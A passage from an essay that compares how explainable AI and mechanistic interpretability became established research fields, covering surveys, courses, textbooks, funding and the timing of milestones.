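The second wave's surveys show how quickly its subject grew. In 2022, the broad survey by Räuker, Casper and colleagues had a single subsection on circuits. In 2024, Bereska and Gavves devoted a whole survey to mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe it as a comprehensive overview that organizes the field's concepts into a single classification in the context of AI safety. Sharkey and colleagues' survey of unsolved problems first appeared in January 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that September. By then, sparse autoencoders also had their own survey.

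The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues is close to a textbook. It has about 128 pages of main text, followed by a table of symbols and a mathematical appendix, and it comes with notebooks that reproduce key findings. Induction heads serve as a case study three times, for extracting features, finding circuits and studying how a mechanism forms during training, so a student can see several methods applied to the same example.

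Two of the survey's features would be unusual in a textbook. In its overview of methods, citations are orange for formally published work and green for research without peer review, so readers can see how much of the field rests on each. It also covers the first wave's main tools, LIME, Shapley-based methods and saliency maps, only briefly, because they identify which inputs matter but not the computation that connects them to the output.

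Barez and colleagues write in their survey that researchers use the terms "feature", "concept" and "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently. They also note that many researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, though this is largely untested. They propose a framework for evaluating claims because researchers often accept explanations that merely seem plausible.

One problem it lists for sparse autoencoders is that their features can be unstable. Two researchers who train the same kind of autoencoder on the same model, starting from different random numbers, may get different features. A textbook could explain how to train the autoencoder but couldn't present either set as the definitive features of the model.

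### What two courses teach

Universities were teaching interpretability before Molnar's first edition. *Human-Centered Machine Learning*, a course at the German research institute MPI-SWS, began in October 2018 and covered fairness and interpretability in its first half. There may have been earlier courses.

In January 2020, two months before *Zoom In* was published, MIT's *Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks* offered seven practical sessions to up to 30 students. The instructors included Julius Adebayo, who had tested saliency maps, and Yonatan Belinkov, David Bau and Jacob Andreas, who later took part in the New England workshops. The course covered images and language and combined saliency maps with probing, which would have made the boundary between the waves hard for students to see.

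In 2023, Harvard taught a 13-week graduate course called *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Stanford first offered its mechanistic interpretability course, CS 221M, in spring 2026, with five weeks of lectures followed mostly by guest speakers.

| Subject | Harvard, 2023 | Stanford, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How people use explanations | One week | – |
| Models built to be understandable | One week | – |
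| Input attribution, such as LIME and saliency maps | Two weeks | Part of one lecture |
| Counterfactual explanations for the people affected | One week | – |
| Attention and human concepts | One week | – |
| Tracing outputs to training data | Part of one week | – |
| Fairness, privacy and robustness | One week | – |
| Circuits | One week | No lecture of their own |
| Probes | A related method, in the week on concepts | One lecture |
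| Steering a model by changing its activity | – | One lecture |
| Causal abstraction | – | One lecture |
| Causal mediation analysis, which includes activation patching | – | One lecture |
| Sparse autoencoders | – | In the course description |

Each course teaches input attribution and how to train classifiers on a model's internal activity. Harvard taught the use of classifiers through a 2018 method by Been Kim and colleagues that tests whether a human concept, such as stripes, affects a model's answer. Harvard's week on mechanistic interpretability also included Tracr, a tool that turns a human-written program into Transformer weights so that researchers can test their methods on a network whose algorithm they already know.

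The Harvard and Stanford syllabuses both used the word "counterfactual", but with different meanings. At Harvard it meant a change that would have got a rejected applicant the loan, while at Stanford it meant an altered input for an experiment, such as one that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum.

Timing explains some of the difference, since sparse autoencoders became popular only after the Harvard course ended. But Stanford's schedule also has no session on testing explanations with users or on models built to be understandable, though researchers had studied both for years. A student who completed the course might be able to find the part of a loan model that responds to income but not know how to explain to an applicant why the loan was refused.

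Northeastern University (2026) also taught probes, steering, activation patching and input attribution that spring, in Bau's course on "neural mechanics", and Bau Lab's *Introduction & Course Overview* lists sparse autoencoders among the methods. Northeastern gave more time to circuits and the logit lens, while Stanford gave more to the theory of causal abstraction. The overlap is good evidence that teachers share a set of tools, although the courses were not fully independent, since Bau was a guest lecturer at Stanford.

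Other courses combine the waves. Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) starts mostly with mechanistic methods and then moves to human-centered ones. An online course in Duke University's explainable AI program teaches features, circuits and superposition. First-wave teaching has also continued. The university course *Interpretable and Explainable AI* opened in January 2026 with the position paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim.

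### Notebooks in place of a textbook

The second wave has at least one book. Tsugrii (2026) published *First Principles of Mechanistic Interpretability* free online on January 14, with 15 chapters covering theory as well as techniques. Neither the Stanford nor the Northeastern schedule lists it or any other textbook. Northeastern's classes had already begun when the book came out, so its absence is weak evidence about its quality.

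Teachers work from online sources instead. For a February 2026 lecture, Minneker (2026) listed five key references in *Interpretability*. Four were reports that Anthropic published on its own website, and the fifth was the LessWrong post that introduced the logit lens.

Notebooks can replace much of a textbook. Most of Stanford's lectures on methods came with one. Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* allotted three-quarters of the grade to recreating and explaining a key figure from a published paper, either in a notebook or in a code repository with a short report. This work was graded mainly on whether another student could follow it. The University of Amsterdam's *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (2025) similarly had students read foundational papers and then apply existing software in group projects. Outside universities, BlueDot assigns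 the ARENA tutorials.

The first wave used similar teaching materials. Molnar's textbook is a free web document under continuous revision, MIT taught with notebooks in 2020, and Harvard's 2023 reading list consisted of papers and online essays. The lack of a publisher's textbook is therefore weak evidence that the second wave has nothing settled to teach.

Notebooks can also become unavailable, unlike a printed copy of Molnar's second edition. Some of the lab links on MIT's course page are now broken. A notebook usually demonstrates one method, so a student can finish it without learning when a simpler one would work better. Molnar's book helps readers choose by discussing each method's strengths and weaknesses.

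Some teachers supply that judgment themselves. Minneker wanted students to know when testing a model's behavior is enough. UC Berkeley's graduate reading group *AI Interpretability* (2026) reserved its last two weeks for the field's limits.

Researchers in the second wave share a set of tools but agree much less about what their results prove. Notebooks are well suited to teaching the tools. A textbook author would also have to decide which results to trust, and those decisions could soon be out of date. An author writing in mid-2024 would probably have given sparse autoencoders a central chapter, but by March 2025 Google DeepMind's team had made them a lower priority.

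## How quickly each wave became established

By January 2026, almost six years after *Zoom In*, mechanistic interpretability had a recurring workshop, university courses and a free online textbook. Explainable AI had all three within four years of its first ICML workshop, but by then its name was more than 15 years old. Which wave became established faster depends on the starting date chosen for each.

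### Seven milestones

The table measures the time to each milestone from two events, the first known public use of the wave's name and its first open workshop. These took place in July 2004 and June 2016 for explainable AI, and in March 2020 and July 2024 for mechanistic interpretability. A minus sign means that the milestone came before the workshop, and a range means that only the milestone's year is certain.

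| Milestone | Explainable AI | Years from name | Years from workshop | Mechanistic interpretability | Years from name | Years from workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring open workshop | June 2016 | 11.9 | 0 | July 2024 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Dedicated funding | August 2016 | 12.0 | 0.1 | October 2021 | 1.6 | −2.7 |
| National policy | 2017 | 12.4 to 13.4 | 0.5 to 1.5 | July 2025 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
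| Major survey | February 2018 | 13.6 | 1.6 | 2024 | 3.8 to 4.8 | −0.6 to 0.4 |
| Textbook | April 2019 | 14.7 | 2.8 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| University course | January 2020 | 15.5 | 3.6 | 2025 | 4.8 to 5.8 | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| Regular meeting of its own | July 2023 | 19.0 | 7.1 | August 2024 | 4.4 | 0.1 |

Several of these dates are debatable. The table dates funding from the first calls for proposals, but the money for explainable AI came slightly later. DARPA's May 2017 budget document shows nothing for the program in fiscal 2016 and $11 million for fiscal 2017. For mechanistic interpretability, the table uses the date of a call from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, though companies were already paying people to do this work.

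The policy date for explainable AI comes from *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (2021), a review of AI for predicting faults in industrial equipment. It credits China's 2017 AI development plan and DARPA's program with promoting explainable AI. The American AI plan of July 2025 mentions interpretability in general but not mechanistic interpretability.

The course dates are for courses mostly about the subject. Including courses that only partly covered it would move the dates to October 2018 and 2023. The last row is the least equal comparison, because the first World Conference on Explainable AI had 94 full papers and the first New England workshop had 21 posters. Mechanistic interpretability still doesn't seem to have an international conference.

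Counting from when each field was named, mechanistic interpretability reached every milestone faster than explainable AI. Counting from each field's first workshop, it was faster on every later milestone except national policy, where the ranges overlap. But people usually date explainable AI from 2016 and mechanistic interpretability from 2020, and on those dates explainable AI was faster on six of the seven milestones. That comparison counts from a workshop for explainable AI and from a research paper for mechanistic interpretability, so explainable AI has already reached its first milestone when the count begins.

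### Other starting dates

The choice of start matters even within a single wave.

| Starting event | Years to first open workshop | Years to regular meeting of its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Explainable AI** | | |
| McCarthy's idea, 1958 | About 58 | About 65 |
| First use of the name, July 2004 | 11.9 | 19.0 |
| DARPA formulates its program, 2015 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 7.6 to 8.6 |
| First ICML workshop, June 2016 | 0 | 7.1 |
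| **Mechanistic interpretability** | | |
| *Distill* article on feature visualization, November 2017 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Circuits thread begins, March 2020 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| First Transformer Circuits paper, December 2021 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Neither 1958 nor 2004 is a good starting date for measuring how quickly explainable AI became a field. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* traces the underlying idea to 1958, when John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, described systems that would be transparent by design. In 2004, the name applied to software for simulation games, as *XAI for Cybersecurity* (2022) points out. Few people used the name for most of the 12 years between then and the first workshop, so that gap does not represent slow progress toward a field.

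March 2020 is the best starting date for mechanistic interpretability. November 2017 is arguably too early, because feature visualization did not yet involve reading algorithms from the weights. December 2021 is too late, because Open Philanthropy had already asked for research in the style of the Circuits thread in October 2021.

The closest equivalent for explainable AI is around 2015, when DARPA formulated its program and, by one account, interest in the subject began to grow rapidly. Counting from these starting dates, explainable AI took about a year to reach an open workshop, and mechanistic interpretability took more than four years.

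### Who paid and who was supposed to use the results

The two waves worked in different ways, which helps explain the gap.

| | Explainable AI | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | DARPA, later other public funders | Companies and charities, with some public money |
| How researchers published | Mostly workshops, conferences and journals | Mostly blogs, forums and company websites until mid-2023 |
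| Intended user | People who act on a system's output | Researchers and safety auditors |
| Test of success | Does the explanation help its user? | Does it correctly describe the network's computation? |

DARPA's program focused on end users, and Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reaffirmed that focus in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021) as the program ended. This focus made success hard to measure. According to *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), an account by program participants, the user studies posed many challenges, including developing reasonable quantitative measures.

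Olah wrote the interpretability section of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call with a different reader in mind. He argued that testing can catch only the safety problems people think to test for. Programmers find many unexpected problems in ordinary software by reading the code. If researchers could turn a neural network into an algorithm that people can read, auditors could find such problems in AI the same way.

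Olah wanted researchers to separate the several meanings that a single neuron can have, so that they could interpret the connections between neurons. An auditor who found that a "female" neuron makes a "nurse" neuron more active and a "doctor" neuron less active would probably conclude that the model is biased. But if the first neuron responds to wheels, women and trees, and the second to cars, nurses and waterfalls, the connection could mean many things.

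The call suggested three possible standards for fully understanding a network:

- Researchers can explain every neuron and show that each explanation follows from the weights and the explanations of the previous layer.
- They have a theory that accounts for every parameter.
- They can write the weights by hand, without consulting the original network, and reproduce what it does.

According to Olah, researchers had roughly met all three for the curve detectors, the largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered, with about 50,000 parameters.

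None of these standards requires an experiment with users, so researchers could test claims using only a computer. This helped individuals get results quickly. It should also have made mechanistic interpretability quicker to establish as a field, but researchers had little need for an academic workshop while they could post their results online. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some people in AI alignment opposed publication altogether. The four-year wait for an open workshop was therefore partly a choice, and it was a poor measure of how fast the research was developing.

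### Public money and disclosed private money

DARPA's spending on explainable AI for fiscal 2017 to 2019 adds up to $47.4 million, based on the yearly figures in its 2018 and 2019 budget documents, although 2019 was still in progress. The agency had originally requested more for 2018, at $23.84 million.

Private funding is harder to add up. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, open to academics, companies and independent researchers, offered up to $1 million per project for up to two years. In April 2022, its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* listed awards totaling $14,459,002 and named 24 recipients, six of them apparently funded for interpretability. A version updated in March 2024 raised the total to $15,700,072 and named 23 recipients, five of them for interpretability. Neither version divides the money by subject. If every named recipient received the same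 amount, about $3.5 million went to interpretability.

| Source | Date | Amount | Only for interpretability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's XAI program | Fiscal 2017–2019 | $47.4 million | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 call | Awards from April 2022 | $15.7 million | No |
| Open Philanthropy, follow-up grant to Northeastern University | After April 2022 | $562,128 | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy, another grant to Northeastern | September 2023 | $116,072 | Yes |
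| Open Philanthropy, grant to Atticus Geiger's group | September 2024 | $737,000 | Yes, including teaching |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | 2025 | About $40 million planned | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million per project | Yes |

The follow-up grant supported David Bau's research on language models. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University* says the 2023 grant was for mechanistic interpretability. Geiger's grant, listed in Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*, also pays for open course materials and a mentoring program, so philanthropic funding helped produce some of the teaching milestones. The $40 million in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* was for technical AI safety research in general, whereas Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, limited its call to interpretability. *Request for Proposals,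 AI Interpretability (2026)* describes that call as a pilot program on detecting and reducing deceptive behavior in AI models, with a deadline of May 26, 2026, but gives no total budget.

DARPA made larger individual awards than Open Philanthropy. Oregon State's team received $6.5 million from DARPA, according to *OSU Gets $6.5M DARPA Grant for AI Research* (2017), and Charles River Analytics valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million. Together, these awards were worth about as much as all the projects from Open Philanthropy's call as of April 2022. DARPA could pay for large teams that included psychologists, while Open Philanthropy mostly funded individual professors and their students.

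These figures can't show which wave cost more because they leave out what companies spend on interpretability, which could easily exceed the charities' grants. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not appear to have published their spending. A company team of 20 would match DARPA's spending for fiscal 2018 if salaries, computing and other costs came to about $870,000 a person. The charities' totals are also incomplete, since the table leaves out smaller funders and any undisclosed grants.

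### Why the speeds might differ

One possible explanation is that mechanistic interpretability inherited people, methods and venues from earlier research. For example, *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) discusses work by Bau and colleagues among the efforts in DARPA's reports on explainable AI. Bau later received money from Open Philanthropy and helped organize the New England workshops. All five interpretability recipients on the charity's 2024 list worked at universities, so the charity did not have to build a research community from nothing. Language researchers had already developed probing and activation patching, and ICML had hosted interpretability workshops since 2016.

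Inheritance from the earlier wave may explain why courses and a textbook followed the 2024 workshop so quickly, but it does not explain why the workshop itself took so long. A suitable meeting already existed, since ICML held its fifth interpretability workshop only four months after *Zoom In* appeared. Many newcomers came from outside machine learning and stayed on their own forums, so they could use some of the earlier methods without joining the institutions built around them.

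The growth of AI research is a second possible explanation. The five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's count accepted about six times as many papers in 2024 as in 2017, so organizers had far more potential authors to draw on. The first mechanistic interpretability workshop accepted 93 papers, about four times as many as the first ICML interpretability workshop in 2016. Overall growth could account for that difference in size, but it explains little about timing, because having more researchers makes a workshop easier to fill while also increasing competition for a place on the conference program.

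The arrival of powerful language models better explains the timing. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many researchers moved into language research after models such as GPT-3 appeared, and the Circuits researchers did so in 2021. Six of the seven milestones for mechanistic interpretability fall between the start of 2024 and January 2026, when language models were already in wide use. Six of the seven for explainable AI fall between June 2016 and January 2020, after deep learning had produced successful models that few people could understand. In both fields, most of the institutions appeared close together, once many people had a reason to want them.

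However, milestones can also cluster because each makes the next easier. A workshop produces more papers for a survey to cover, and a survey gives teachers something to assign. To separate this effect from demand, researchers could look at other areas of AI safety that language models made urgent at the same time but that had no earlier field to draw on. If those areas took just as long to get a workshop and a course, building on an earlier field probably made little difference.

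### What two connected cases can teach a forecaster

Suppose someone wants to estimate how long a new area of AI research will take to get its first open workshop. It is tempting to assume that the answer will fall somewhere between explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability. Even if all three areas were independent and developed by the same process, the chance of that would be only one in three, because the new area would be equally likely to be the fastest, the slowest or the one in the middle. With *n* earlier cases, the chance that a new one falls within their range is

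*P* = (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

For two cases this is 1/3. A forecaster would need 19 cases to reach 90%.

These two cases provide less evidence than two independent ones would, because they share people, methods, a host conference and the rise of deep learning. NLP interpretability is a possible third case. Its researchers were publishing focused studies by 2016, about two years before the first BlackboxNLP workshop. But this case is not independent either, because many of those researchers worked on the same kinds of model, and mechanistic interpretability researchers later adopted their methods.

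All three areas also succeeded, and the comparison leaves out areas that never got beyond a few papers, so these dates can't show how likely a new area is to become established. A forecaster in 2010 could reasonably have counted explainable AI as a failure, because the term was six years old and had not caught on.

Intervals between milestones are somewhat more useful because they do not depend on choosing a start date for each field. Explainable AI went from a major survey to a textbook in 14 months, and mechanistic interpretability took one to two years to do the same. The similarity could be a coincidence, and no course examined here assigns the mechanistic interpretability textbook.

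The time from a field's start to its first workshop ranges from about six months to almost seven years, depending on which of the more plausible starting dates is used. This range is narrow enough to reject a forecast of a few weeks or several decades, but too wide to choose between two years and five. A better forecast would need data from perhaps 20 research areas, including some that failed, with the starting event and the milestones chosen before anyone looked up the dates.
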